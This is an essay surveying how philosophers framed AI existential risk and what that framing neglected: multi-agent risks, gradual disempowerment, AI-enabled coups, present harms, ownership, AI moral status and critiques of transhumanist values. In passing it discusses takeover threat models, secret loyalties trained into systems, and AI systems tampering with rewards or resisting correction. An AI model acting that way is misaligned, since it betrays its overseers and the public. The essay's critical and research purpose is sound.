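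Critics accuse the companies of "ethics-washing", or hiring philosophers to look responsible. Outsiders can't easily judge this, but some of the companies' claims look suspicious. According to The Week, Altman said that OpenAI employed "hundreds of moral philosophers" when it designed ChatGPT's rules. If so, nearly all of them must have been brief consultants, since neither Daily Nous nor its readers named any philosopher working at OpenAI in 2026. Askell's case is different because she writes a document that Anthropic uses in training.

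Several of the philosophers who first framed the problem work outside both universities and companies. Bostrom has his own small institute. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, a former FHI research scholar, wrote *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) at the nonprofit Forethought. The paper covers problems that very fast progress could bring, from seizures of power to the ownership of space.

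People trained in fields other than philosophy do most of the safety research. Anthropic told Axios (*Help wanted*, 2026) that it employs hundreds of people dedicated to safety, compared with the five philosophers on the Daily Nous list. Many of them try to make models misbehave and then fix the problems they find. OpenAI was offering between $295,000 and $445,000 a year for a researcher on biological and chemical risks. Outside the companies, evaluators such as METR and Britain's AI Security Institute test the models. AI systems have also started to do alignment research. Roytburg and Miller counted 9,634 people whose papers at the twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 were all on safety, though they sorted papers by keywords and the total includes many people who had written only one paper.

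Anyone hoping to follow Askell should probably learn to program. A Daily Nous reader who was about to finish a doctorate in AI ethics and governance wrote that most openings at AI companies required hands-on experience programming AI systems, which the doctorate hadn't provided.

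## Questions the framing put first and questions it left out

People who adopted the philosophers' ideas also adopted a sense of which questions mattered most. In the standard story, one machine quickly escapes control and humanity as a whole loses. Critics have named many questions that get little attention in this story. But they could draw up a similar list for any field, since no field can study everything. Some questions also go unstudied for reasons unrelated to how philosophers described the problem.

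### A test for neglect

It helps to fix a test before judging particular cases. Take the founding texts to be Bostrom's 2002 paper and 2014 book, Chalmers's 2010 paper and Ord's 2020 book. A neglected question counts against the framing only if:

- the founding texts passed over it;
- people who thought in terms of those texts' concepts would tend to look away from it; and
- no other cause explains the gap as well, such as lack of money, the difficulty of the question or the technology of the day.

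A paragraph that plays no part in a text's main argument shouldn't count as covering a question. But it would be unfair to blame a book from 2014 for leaving out products launched ten years later.

FHI's record supports both sides. Sandberg writes that the institute mainly studied "risk purely from AI systems with no human maliciousness". But his report lists work on races between AI developers, malicious use, the open publication of research, the sharing of AI's benefits and the ethics of digital minds. He adds that FHI deliberately left many worthy topics to others, so a topic missing from its work may have been studied elsewhere.

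### Many systems at once

Bostrom's best-known argument concerns one machine with a decisive lead. In 2002 he also sketched a future in which machine minds compete until they have given up everything valuable, and *Superintelligence* has a chapter on worlds with many powerful systems. But most technical researchers after him studied how to make one machine do what one person wants.

Two researchers who shared the worry about extinction objected to this emphasis early on. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, describe the use of AI as delegation, in which people hand tasks to machines, and sort cases by how many people and machines there are. They propose 29 directions for research:

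| Who delegates to what | Everyday example | Research directions |
|---|---|---|
| One person to one system | A traveller asks an assistant to plan a trip | 12 |
| One person to several systems | A manager runs a fleet of delivery robots | 8 |
| Several people to one system | A town council shares a planning program | 5 |
| Several people to several systems | Rival banks use rival trading programs | 4 |

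Critch and Krueger argue that even if researchers learned how to make one system obey one person, that arrangement wouldn't last. Suppose a company builds a powerful system that does exactly what the company wants. Outsiders will demand a share of control because so much depends on the system. The founders may also quarrel over how to use it, especially if they never discussed it because they didn't expect to succeed. The company can make money by selling copies, and rivals who see what the system can do will try to build their own. Soon many people are directing many systems, and knowing how to make one machine obey one owner isn't enough to predict what will happen when they all interact.

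Their real example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading programs belonging to competing owners caused a sudden fall in the American stock market. They also imagine a case in which nobody builds anything dangerous. Group A runs a powerful system that lacks one key ability. Group B publishes an algorithm that supplies this ability, and A's system finds it and becomes unstoppable. Each group could have tested its own work thoroughly and found nothing wrong.

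Critch and Krueger also set superintelligence aside at the start and ask whether a system could transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way that people couldn't stop. One narrow ability might be enough for this. A virus can kill a large animal by copying itself quickly, though it isn't cleverer than the animal. Someone waiting for a machine that beats us at nearly everything might therefore miss a dangerous system with a narrower ability.

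An optimist could reply that people will manage the interactions by ordinary means, as governments did when they agreed to stop producing the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. That agreement came only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. Critch and Krueger don't say whether this optimism is right, but they think it wise to prepare in case it is wrong.

The framing is partly to blame for the focus on one person and one system, because the concepts of a decisive advantage and a control problem both suggest a single machine. But there was also good reason to study that case, since it is the simplest and nobody had solved it. Even Critch and Krueger devoted more of their research directions to it than to any other case.

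The effect of the framing can be hard to separate from other causes. For example, a team of AI agents might act less safely than a single agent because each one leaves the checking to the others.

The story of a lone machine would not lead anyone to look for this possibility, because it has no other machines for the first to work with. But AI agents like today's did not exist in 2014, so nobody could have tested the possibility on them. That limit explains the lack of early experiments at least as well as the framing does. It explains the lack of theory less well, because economists had studied interacting agents for decades.

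### Harm that builds up slowly

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). A decisive catastrophe is a sudden, overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. In an accumulative one, many smaller harms weaken a society until it can't withstand a shock it would once have survived. Manipulation makes people distrust the news, insecure software exposes power stations to attack, and surveillance and lost jobs turn citizens against their governments.

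Such a danger can grow much larger without anyone noticing a turning point. If the annual chance that some shock will cause a collapse is 0.1% now and doubles every ten years, it will be 6.4% in sixty years, even though each year's chance is only about 7% higher than the previous year's.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, who had worked at FHI, and five co-authors, including Krueger, describe a slow catastrophe in which no machine plans to take over. Their argument goes roughly like this:

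1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
2. AI could replace people in most of these roles, and competition will push firms and states to let it.
3. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them, and people have less power to insist.
4. The losses reinforce one another. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies is less likely to protect citizens from those companies.
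5. People could therefore lose their influence over the future permanently.

The weakest step in the argument is from being economically useless to being powerless. Pensioners produce little, but in many countries they are among the best-protected groups because they vote. People who saw the danger coming could also use their remaining power to pass laws to protect themselves. The argument therefore depends heavily on competition. A country that kept people in charge of every important decision might fall behind one that didn't, so citizens might have to choose between influence at home and strength abroad.

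The founding texts allow for gradual catastrophes. Bostrom's "whimpers" are slow by definition, and Ord mentions a gradual slide into a future that AI controls. But the concepts people took from them, such as the treacherous turn and the decisive strategic advantage, are about a moment when power changes hands. The best-known probability estimates also reflect this focus. Carlsmith's six premises require systems that seek power and do a trillion dollars of damage, so his figure leaves out a peaceful handover in which no system seeks power.

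The technology of the day doesn't explain the gap very well, because people near FHI were already studying what would happen if machines replaced workers. Sandberg describes an Oxford programme on future technology, started in 2011, in which Carl Frey and Michael Osborne produced the widely quoted estimate that 47% of jobs may be at risk from automation. Separate Oxford programmes on employment then continued that work. Automation became a subject for labour economists, while researchers on existential risk concentrated on machines with goals of their own. In 2020, however, Critch and Krueger listed people's economic displacement and growing dependence on machines among the social conditions that could lead to extinction. That was before ChatGPT, so others could have made the connection too.

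Few people took up slow disempowerment, partly because it is a hard subject that involves economics, politics and culture. Even so, its neglect is one of the strongest arguments against the framing. Bostrom described the possibility in 2002, but it took more than twenty years to become a major topic. Several of the people who developed it came from the field, so the framing seems to have delayed the question but not prevented it.

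### People who use AI to seize power

FHI's 2018 report on misuse dealt with criminals and hostile states. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, dealt with people who already hold high positions, such as heads of state, generals and AI company executives.

Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs the cooperation of many others, who can refuse. AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of soldiers and officials. Suppose a plotter needs 100 officers, and each has a 5% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is:

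0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%

Now suppose the plotter needs 100 copies of one AI model, which also has a 5% chance of refusing. The copies will probably all decide the same way, so the chance that they all obey is about 95%. Real officers influence one another, and a coup can survive a few refusals, so this example overstates the difference. But it shows why replacing many people with copies of one system is dangerous even if the system is as principled as the people.

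Davidson and colleagues discuss three ways AI could enable a coup. A leader could openly order systems that are loyal only to him or her. Someone with access to a system's training could give it a secret loyalty, which it might keep when the army or the government starts using it. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is extremely good at strategy, weapons design or hacking. They recommend that developers train systems to refuse to help with a coup, that auditors look for hidden loyalties, and that no small group have sole access to the most powerful systems.

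If solving the control problem means only that a machine does what its operator wants, a solution would make a coup easier. Bostrom's 2002 paper has one paragraph on a small group that controls the first superintelligence, but the later arguments are mostly phrased in terms of what "we" want from the machine, as if the people giving the orders agreed with one another.

Researchers had a reasonable case for studying control first, because if nobody can control a superintelligence, it hardly matters who is trying to. This case is much weaker if fairly obedient systems exist for years before superintelligence, since those systems might be enough for a coup. Researchers may also have said little about coups because writing about how to seize power might help somebody do it. FHI studied such "information hazards", its term for true information that can cause harm. This concern could explain why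 they didn't describe methods in detail, but not why they said so little about safeguards.

The framing is also partly responsible for this gap, because it made human malice look like a side issue, although FHI did study some forms of it. But by 2025, seizures of power had become one of the main concerns of MacAskill and his colleagues at Forethought.

### Harms already happening

A biased hiring program or a face-recognition system that leads to a wrongful arrest can ruin someone's life, but neither is an existential risk, and the category exists partly to exclude such cases. The founding texts do not discuss them, and anyone who ranks problems by existential risk will focus on others. But the framing left these harms out only if research on them also suffered, and it is not obvious that it did.

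Other researchers were already working on the questions this framing left out. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) compares three research communities and the danger that most concerns each: extinction for AI safety, inequity for fair machine learning, and accidents for work on robots and other machines that operate around people. Research on fairness grew out of data mining and older concerns about biased computer systems. It gained momentum when the news organization ProPublica reported racial inequalities in software that courts used in pretrial detention decisions. Research on accidents came from ergonomics and fields such as aerospace.

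These communities would probably have been separate even if Bostrom had never written about AI. Andrus and colleagues criticize AI safety for considering society mainly when humanity's survival is at stake, but they also criticize the other two communities. Work on machines around people, for example, concentrates on one person and one robot and contains little about society at large.

### Counting the papers

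Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, tried to find out what AI safety papers are about. They searched two large databases for papers that combined terms for AI with forms of the words "safe", "robust" or "align", and stopped on 1 November 2023. They also followed references from 11 influential papers. Together, these searches gave them 2,783 candidates, and they kept 383 after reading.

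Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, as when slight blurring causes a program to misclassify a picture. The smallest group, on "undesirable behavior", covered systems that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction, and included the few papers directly about existential risk. They conclude that AI safety is much broader than its association with existential risk suggests, and that it continues the older tradition of making aircraft, medicines and power stations safe.

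The search method makes this result more likely. Searching for "robust" is bound to find many papers about noise, whether or not their authors consider themselves safety researchers. The categories also split up the philosophers' themes. Papers about machines whose goals differ from human preferences, for example, come under "lack of control enforcement", a different and larger group. The search also leaves out most preprints, much of the AI companies' research and all discussion on LessWrong, where the philosophers had most influence. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these omissions. Their count is good evidence that the philosophers' questions didn't come to dominate the peer-reviewed literature, but weaker evidence about what the philosophers' followers neglected.

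Roytburg and Miller examined the separation between AI safety and AI ethics, by which they mean research on present harms such as bias. They used keywords to select 6,442 of 102,329 conference papers, and had a language model check the selection. Of the selected papers, 2,874 were purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 on both. The safety and ethics groups are almost the same size, so interest in safety hasn't left present harms unstudied at these conferences.

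AI safety and AI ethics researchers tend to collaborate within their own field. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one field, compared with the roughly 51% expected if these authors had chosen partners without regard to field. Chains of five or fewer collaborations connected only 16.9% of pairs made up of a safety author and an ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the field labels at random.

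The 83.1% figure probably overstates how sharp the division is. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations, and 68.2% of ethics authors', were with their own side. All three figures can be right only if about 47 of every 100 collaborations were between safety authors, 36 between ethics authors and 17 between the two sides. That leaves none for authors whose papers used both vocabularies, so the calculation must either leave them out or assign each of them to one side. These authors make up 2,328 of the 4,564 people in the network, so about half of the authors with at least two papers had already worked in both vocabularies to some extent.

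Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two sides, which they take as a sign that contact depends on a small elite. But with shuffled labels the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration arises because a few researchers write papers with a great many people, whatever their subject.

The study can't show why the communities separated. Roytburg and Miller describe a complaint from each side. Ethics researchers say that speculation about unlikely disasters diverts money, talent and attention from people whom AI is harming now. Safety researchers say that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" are hard to turn into anything an engineer can build. The even split in papers weakens the first complaint as it applies to research, but the complaint could still be true of donations or politicians' time, which the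 study didn't measure.

### What "AI safety" should mean

Even if both kinds of harm get enough research, the name of a field can affect who gets funding and who advises governments. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue against defining AI safety by future catastrophes. They would include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems.

They judge a definition by whether it explains what unites the work that clearly belongs to the field and whether it helps to reduce the harm that AI does. They think that a definition based on catastrophe does badly on both counts. Much of the best-known safety research consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection with catastrophe. A chatbot may produce both hate speech and instructions for making a bomb because its training text contained both. If only the bomb instructions count as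 a safety problem, the definition separates two problems that have a common cause and perhaps a common solution.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also expect the narrow definition to do practical harm. Work on present harms would automatically get lower priority, and the people who understand those harms would be left out of policy discussions. Researchers who study existing models would have to argue that their results will apply to far more powerful ones. People who already think catastrophe is what matters are the most likely to make that argument, so others would find it harder to join the field. Companies could also talk about distant dangers while resisting rules about what they sell today.

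One objection to the wider definition is that catastrophic risks would get less attention. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that these risks would lose only their automatic priority. Work on them will still come first if it reduces more harm than other work does, though they suspect it won't.

This reply is fair, but people would still disagree about how much harm a project prevents, which depends on how likely a catastrophe is and on whether we count people who might live in the distant future. A longtermist could accept the wider definition and go on funding the same projects. The definition would make more difference to who gets invited to conferences and hearings. Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend shared journals and conferences, and think that AI companies shouldn't have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. But a specialized team can have advantages, just as a cancer ward can in a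 hospital that treats all kinds of illness.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that the wider definition also leaves out much of the work on power and legitimacy, because those questions don't fit naturally into the language of reducing harm. Yet elsewhere they say that private concentration of power clearly belongs to AI safety. Both statements can be true if concentrated power counts as a safety problem when it causes harm. But that still leaves out an objection people may have to a company making decisions for everyone, even if it makes them well.

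### Who owns and governs AI

*Superintelligence* says that such a machine should be built only for the benefit of all humanity, but says much less about who would enforce this. FHI later studied several parts of the problem. Sandberg cites a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which showed how developers who expect the winner to take everything may choose speed over caution. In 2017 Bostrom examined whether publishing AI research openly reduces inequality between developers or spreads dangerous abilities. FHI started a governance programme that year, which produced a research agenda, a report on China's AI industry and a history of the failed American plan for international control of nuclear weapons after the Second World War.

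FHI's best-known proposal about ownership is the "windfall clause", which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues published in 2020. AI companies would promise to share their profits widely if those profits became extraordinarily large. Such a promise costs a company almost nothing today, which makes it easier to obtain. But it covers only the money, so a company could keep its promise and still have sole control of the most powerful technology in the world.

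The concepts in the founding texts make it easy to overlook the question of whose values an AI should follow. A technical researcher can make a lot of progress on whether a machine's goals match "human values" before having to say whose values they are. In Roytburg and Miller's account, researchers on ethics start with that question. Critch and Krueger show that it matters for safety too. If rival groups shared control of a powerful system, they would have less reason to race one another to build it, and one group's reckless ideas would be less likely to prevail.

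The gap had several other causes. FHI found it very hard to appoint senior people from outside philosophy, although the subject needed lawyers, economists and political scientists. Much of its money came from people who had made fortunes in technology, and they were perhaps less likely than others to fund research into whether private companies should own AI at all. There was also little AI to govern before the 2010s. According to Sandberg, FHI's researchers found the question more pressing once machine learning began to advance quickly.

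These causes explain the late start about as well as the framing does. By 2018 FHI was one of the main places where people studied the governance of advanced AI, so the philosophers and their colleagues did not ignore the subject. It is easier to defend the narrower criticism that they left some questions out, since Sandberg's account of this work covers races, treaties, openness and the distribution of profits but doesn't mention public ownership or what say workers should have in how their employers use AI.

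### Minds that might matter

The philosophers asked whether AI systems have moral status, meaning whether we could wrong the machines themselves, long before most people took the question seriously. Harris (2022), in *The History of AI Rights Research*, finds the question in several of Bostrom's early projects. The World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom co-founded, declared in 1998 that it supported the well-being of all sentient beings, including artificial ones. In a short 2001 note, Bostrom wrote that "Substrate is morally irrelevant". He meant that whether a mind runs on silicon or brain tissue makes no moral difference if it works in the same way and has the same experiences.

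Bostrom and his colleagues later discussed "mind crime", which could happen if a powerful AI simulated people in enough detail to make the simulations conscious and then deleted them. The victims would exist only inside a computer, so people might never notice. At FHI, Bostrom also asked whether running the same conscious program twice produces twice as much experience. According to Sandberg, he concluded that this depends on how the copies run, and that there can be fractional amounts of experience. In 2021 he and Shulman considered digital minds that could get far more well-being than a human can out of the same resources. If we simply add up well-being, such a mind might have a claim to nearly everything we own.

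They were early but not first. In 1964 the philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote that the civil rights of robots might become a real problem much sooner than anyone expected. In 1981 the political scientist Sam Lehman-Wilzig set out possible legal positions for AI, from property to a fully responsible person. In 1992 the law professor Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, and whether it should ever have constitutional rights for its own sake.

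The early writers on AI risk did consider whether an AI could have feelings that matter morally, so the charge that they neglected the question is mistaken. Concern for an AI's welfare is still in some tension with the control problem. Researchers who want to make a system safe may confine it, deceive it about whether a test is real, change its goals or delete it. We would consider it wrong to do most of these things to a person. A philosopher who holds both concerns has to decide how much risk to accept for the sake of a being that may have feelings.

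Bostrom's early interest also had little effect on other academics for a long time. Harris, who works at the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people come to extend moral concern to new groups, searched the full text of 270 publications on the moral consideration of artificial beings. Bostrom's name appeared in 71 and "mind crime" in 13. The counts are rough because Harris didn't check what each match referred to. But he also concludes from reading the literature that the transhumanists had little direct influence on it for years, and that researchers on AI rights often didn't know about one another's work. This question stayed marginal long after the philosophers had raised it, so their choice of topics can't be the only reason other questions stayed marginal.

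## The transhumanist and utilitarian values behind the framing

Some critics trace the choice of questions to the founders' own hopes. In its strongest form, their argument is that the founders wanted a future of enhanced or artificial minds, living far better than we do and spread across space in enormous numbers, and judged futures by the total happiness in them. Anyone with those values will rank a harm by how much of that future it threatens, so a genocide that leaves most of humanity alive matters relatively little, while a worldwide decision to stop at today's technology is a catastrophe. The critics object that few people hold these values, yet the researchers who do advise governments on behalf of humanity.

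### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, call this outlook the "techno-utopian approach". They say it rests on transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize total well-being, if necessary by adding more happy people. In the book chapter version, Cremer and Kemp (2024) describe the approach as an "ideal type", a simplified model that no single author has to match. That is a reasonable method, but any particular philosopher's work may not share the model's faults.

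Cremer and Kemp give figures on how unusual these values are. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 members who replied were men. Neither survey measured what the public wants, and Cremer and Kemp ask for research on that. They accept that an unrepresentative view may be true, but they worry about a field relying on one view when nobody knows which is right.

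Cremer and Kemp's best point is about the order of Ord's plan. Ord wants humanity to first reach "existential security", where existential risk is very low, and then spend a long time deciding what future it wants, which he calls the Long Reflection. But he defines existential risk as a threat to humanity's potential, so we would have to know which futures are worth having before we could tell what threatens them. Ord can reply that extinction rules out every future, and Cremer and Kemp largely agree. That reply doesn't help with questions like whether to give up a technology for good. Ord lists a complete renunciation of technological progress among possible dystopias, so he has already answered part of that question before the Reflection begins.

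Cremer and Kemp also fear that people could use existential risk to justify extreme measures. In a 2019 paper, Bostrom considered what we would have to do if an invention let almost anyone destroy civilization. One possibility was for everybody to wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, monitored by officials and AI. Bostrom's argument is conditional on such an invention, but a would-be dictator could leave out the condition. Cremer and Kemp point to a precedent in the United States, where fear of a sudden nuclear attack led to a system in which the president alone can order a launch. That system didn't depend on utilitarianism or hopes of a posthuman future, so the danger seems to come from believing the stakes are extreme, whatever the reason.

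In *Insidious Imaginaries*, a critical overview of speculation about AI, Grba (2025) adopts much of this argument. Drawing on *Calamity Theory*, a 2021 book by Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods, Grba adds that the field pays little attention to people from marginalized groups and colonized societies. This is a fair complaint about a field that studies how societies end, since some of those peoples have seen their societies destroyed. Bostrom did include genocide in his 2002 grid, but as a terminal, local disaster, outside the category he wanted people to study.

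Grba is less reliable on the arguments about AI. Bostrom argues that power is useful for almost any goal, which doesn't depend on evolution. Grba instead describes him as thinking that any intelligent being will try to dominate others because natural selection made humans and other animals that way.

### TESCREAL and eugenics

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres coined "TESCREAL" for a group of overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism (the belief that people will soon create superhuman intelligence), cosmism (close to extropianism), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Their 2024 paper is about why companies want to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually understood as a system that can do most of what a human mind can. According to the abstract, the values behind this goal come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement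 of the twentieth century, and the people who hold these values today share that movement's racism, sexism and contempt for poor and disabled people.

Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can properly test AGI for safety, because engineers test a product against a specific use and AGI has none. This argument doesn't depend on the history of the eugenics movement.

The charge of eugenics combines several complaints. One concerns the origins of transhumanism. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was also a leading member of Britain's Eugenics Society. This proves little by itself, since several founders of modern statistics were also committed eugenicists and their statistical methods are still accepted. In Truthdig's *Longtermism and Eugenics*, Torres also objects that longtermists have significant connections with people who have expressed racist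 or ableist views.

The most serious complaint concerns what transhumanists have written. In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom discussed "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children and so make the species less intelligent. Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, also by Torres, quotes that passage and points out that "dysgenic" comes from the old eugenic literature, where such fears helped justify forced sterilization. Torres doesn't mention that Bostrom went on to play down the danger. Bostrom noted that IQ scores had been rising, and thought other developments would make the question moot before human evolution had time to matter.

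In *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom says he does not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood". He favours wide parental choice over genetic screening and some kinds of enhancement. There is an important moral difference between letting parents choose and having the state sterilize people. But it doesn't answer every objection, because Cremer and Kemp warn that voluntary enhancement could also create a genetic upper class. These objections to changing human beings are not relevant to whether we could control a machine. The argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't have to rely on IQ either, since Chalmers restated it without the concept of intelligence.

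### The 1996 email

Bostrom was a 23-year-old graduate student in London when he sent the Extropians mailing list his message about race and intelligence. The list was discussing offensive ways of speaking, and he gave a claim about Black people's intelligence as an example of a blunt sentence that he liked and believed. He then used a racial slur to show how he expected most people to hear it.

In his apology, dated 9 January 2023, Bostrom called the email "disgusting" and said he had already apologized within a day of sending it. He blamed unequal access to education, nutrition and health care for some differences in cognitive ability. He left the question of whether genes contribute to differences between groups to others, saying it was not his area of expertise. Torres objected that this left open the claim at the centre of the email, and concluded that Bostrom probably still believed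 it. Oxford's investigation reached the opposite conclusion that August.

People may reasonably think less of Bostrom because of the email, or not want to work with him. It also gives them a reason to check his other work for bias. But none of his arguments about AI uses anything in the email as a premise.

### What the founders believed

Critics often conflate the claims that the founders held these values, that their arguments depend on them, and that the values distorted the research. Someone could accept any one of these claims without the others.

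Some of the founders were clearly transhumanists. Bostrom helped organize the movement and wrote in 2013 that permanently ruling out a transformation of human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp note that Ord devotes much of the last chapter of *The Precipice* to a transhumanist vision of life spreading through space.

It is less clear that they were total utilitarians. Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" says what utilitarians should do, which isn't the same as saying that utilitarianism is true. MacAskill specialized in moral uncertainty. Chalmers argued for an intelligence explosion without relying on either view. Globaia's digest of the TESCREAL paper says that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all of them. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan complains that Torres often writes as if everyone did.

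Even people who share these assumptions can disagree completely about what to do. Brennan compares Yudkowsky with the investor Marc Andreessen. Both expect AI to transform the world and think intelligent beings descended from humanity should spread to the stars. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he thinks it will kill everyone, while Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths that AI could have prevented.

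### Taking the values out of one argument

We can test whether the case about AI depends on the founders' values by taking them out of it. In outline, the case is:

1. Companies may build AI systems more capable than people.
2. They may fail to make these systems do what people want.
3. Such a system could kill everyone.
4. This would be one of the worst things that could happen, because it would prevent a vast and wonderful posthuman future.
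5. So we should make a great effort to prevent it.

The first three steps are claims about technology, so their truth doesn't depend on anyone's values. If we delete everything after the comma in the fourth step, we can still say that killing everyone alive would be terrible, and the conclusion still follows if the danger is large enough. Brennan concludes that the real dispute is about facts, because whether people worry more about AI or climate change depends on whether they think AI might drive us extinct within thirty years.

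That is right about whether to worry but not about what to do. Suppose building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of extinction, and banning it forever leaves a 1% risk from other causes. Let R be the number of times better a surviving future is with superintelligence than without it. If we go by expected value, building it is better when:

0.90 × R > 0.99

that is, when R is more than 1.1. Someone who thinks the two futures are equally good should choose the ban. A transhumanist who thinks the posthuman future is a thousand times better should build, and should still build if the risk of extinction were 99.9%. The estimates of danger are the same for both, but their values lead them to opposite policies.

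A transhumanist like Yudkowsky can want a long halt because waiting is a real choice. The founders' values conflict over how long to wait, since counting future people favours patience, while wanting people alive today to live for centuries favours speed. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) likewise notes that longtermism can lead people either to warn about AGI or to pursue it as necessary for humanity's future.

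Longtermism may also depend on the argument about AI more than that argument depends on longtermism. Longtermists often name AI when asked for the main existential risk we face. Thorstad points out that doubts about the AI argument therefore weaken the case for longtermism and make spending on poverty, global health or climate change relatively more attractive.

### Ord's other reasons

In *The Precipice*, Ord bases his case partly on the number of future people, but also on duties to past generations, who handed down knowledge, institutions and art that we did nothing to earn. If humanity dies out through our carelessness, we fail them as well as our descendants. He also appeals to what he calls civilizational virtue. If humanity were a single person, gambling a whole life for a small gain now would be reckless and impatient, and we would call that a fault of character without adding up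 the happiness at stake.

Either reason can replace the one in the fourth step. A conservative who dislikes the idea of posthumans could accept the duty to the past, and so could a religious believer who thinks of life as a trust. Cremer and Kemp mention another reason from the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent people from being born.

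These reasons support weaker conclusions than strong longtermism does, as Cremer and Kemp rightly say. A duty to past generations can't show that reducing risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point matters more than a billion lives. The duty also applies to smaller disasters. A genocide destroys what one people inherited from its ancestors, so anyone who takes the duty seriously should be more concerned about genocide than Bostrom's category suggests.

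The idea of civilizational virtue has a different weakness, which is that humanity isn't a single person. If a few companies take a risk that most people would refuse, it is strange to blame the whole species for their recklessness. Cremer and Kemp ask who "we" are when Ord writes that we should steer humanity to a place of safety.

### Did the values distort the research?

Knowing where an idea came from can help us find its mistakes, though it doesn't settle whether the idea is true. People who long for superintelligence are likely to overestimate how soon it will come and how much it could do. They have less reason to exaggerate its dangers, since those are an argument against building it. Yudkowsky, for example, stopped trying to hurry superintelligence once he saw a problem with its goals. So the founders' hopes give us more reason to check their claims about AI's power than to dismiss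 their warnings about it.

We would also expect transhumanists to neglect the option of stopping AI development permanently, and there is some evidence that they did. Cremer and Kemp say that the main texts treat halting a technology as infeasible or undesirable, and that *The Precipice* recommends research on aligned AGI even though Ord ranks AI as the greatest risk. As evidence that halting is possible, they cite the 1976 convention against using weather modification as a weapon, which seems to have curtailed further research. But military rivals would probably give up weather weapons more easily than AI, and someone without transhumanist hopes could also think a permanent ban unworkable. Brennan says Torres, who supports a moratorium on AI research, doesn't explain how to enforce it without the threat of force.

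Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, looked for distortion in the research itself by using language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the papers on AI safety, 11% mentioned direct harms to society, compared with 78% of papers on AI ethics. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none made it central. Silva, who draws on Gebru and Torres, considers the neglect of anti-Black racism a feature of the safety movement's intellectual roots.

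The numbers don't establish that cause, because some of the gap between 11% and 78% comes from how Silva defined the fields. Silva assigned each paper to exactly one field based on its title and abstract, and defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination. A paper mainly about discrimination therefore counted as ethics, however much its authors cared about safety.

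Race also gets little attention in the rest of machine learning. Silva found 254 papers that focus on it, 55% of them at three ethics conferences. That leaves about 114 such papers among the roughly 67,600 at the other conferences. At that rate, about four of the safety papers would focus on race, so finding none is only a small shortfall. Most of the neglect must come from researchers who have never heard of transhumanism.

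Silva has better evidence in the rules that AI companies publish for deciding when a model is too dangerous. Most set limits for help with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but none for racial discrimination, though NVIDIA and Cohere do cover discrimination. We would expect roughly these priorities from people who think in terms of existential risk, but also from companies that would rather not accept limits on harms their current products may already cause.

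Hiring and funding are also evidence of the values behind the framing. By Cremer and Kemp's count, Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on the risks of AI by December 2021, twice what it had given for preventing pandemics, though not all the AI money was for existential risk. Cremer and Kemp also describe the field as dominated at its highest levels by analytic moral philosophers. People with that training are good at finding hidden premises but less likely than a historian of genocide to ask who would carry out a terrible order and who would refuse.

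The field did employ some of its critics. Cremer was at FHI when she and Kemp first posted their paper, and Kemp was at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. FHI also employed Avital Balwit, who defended longtermism against Torres. Torres drew attention to Balwit's job in *a harmful idea* before answering the arguments. The job doesn't make the defence wrong, but if most of the people who study a view full-time work for institutions that hold it, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because unconvinced people may never have applied.

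Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies to deliberate on the field's recommendations before governments act on them. Ordinary citizens could say how much better a posthuman future would have to be for them to accept the risk from superintelligence, even if they couldn't easily say whether that risk is 1% or 10%. A philosopher's opinion on that trade-off shouldn't count for more than anyone else's.
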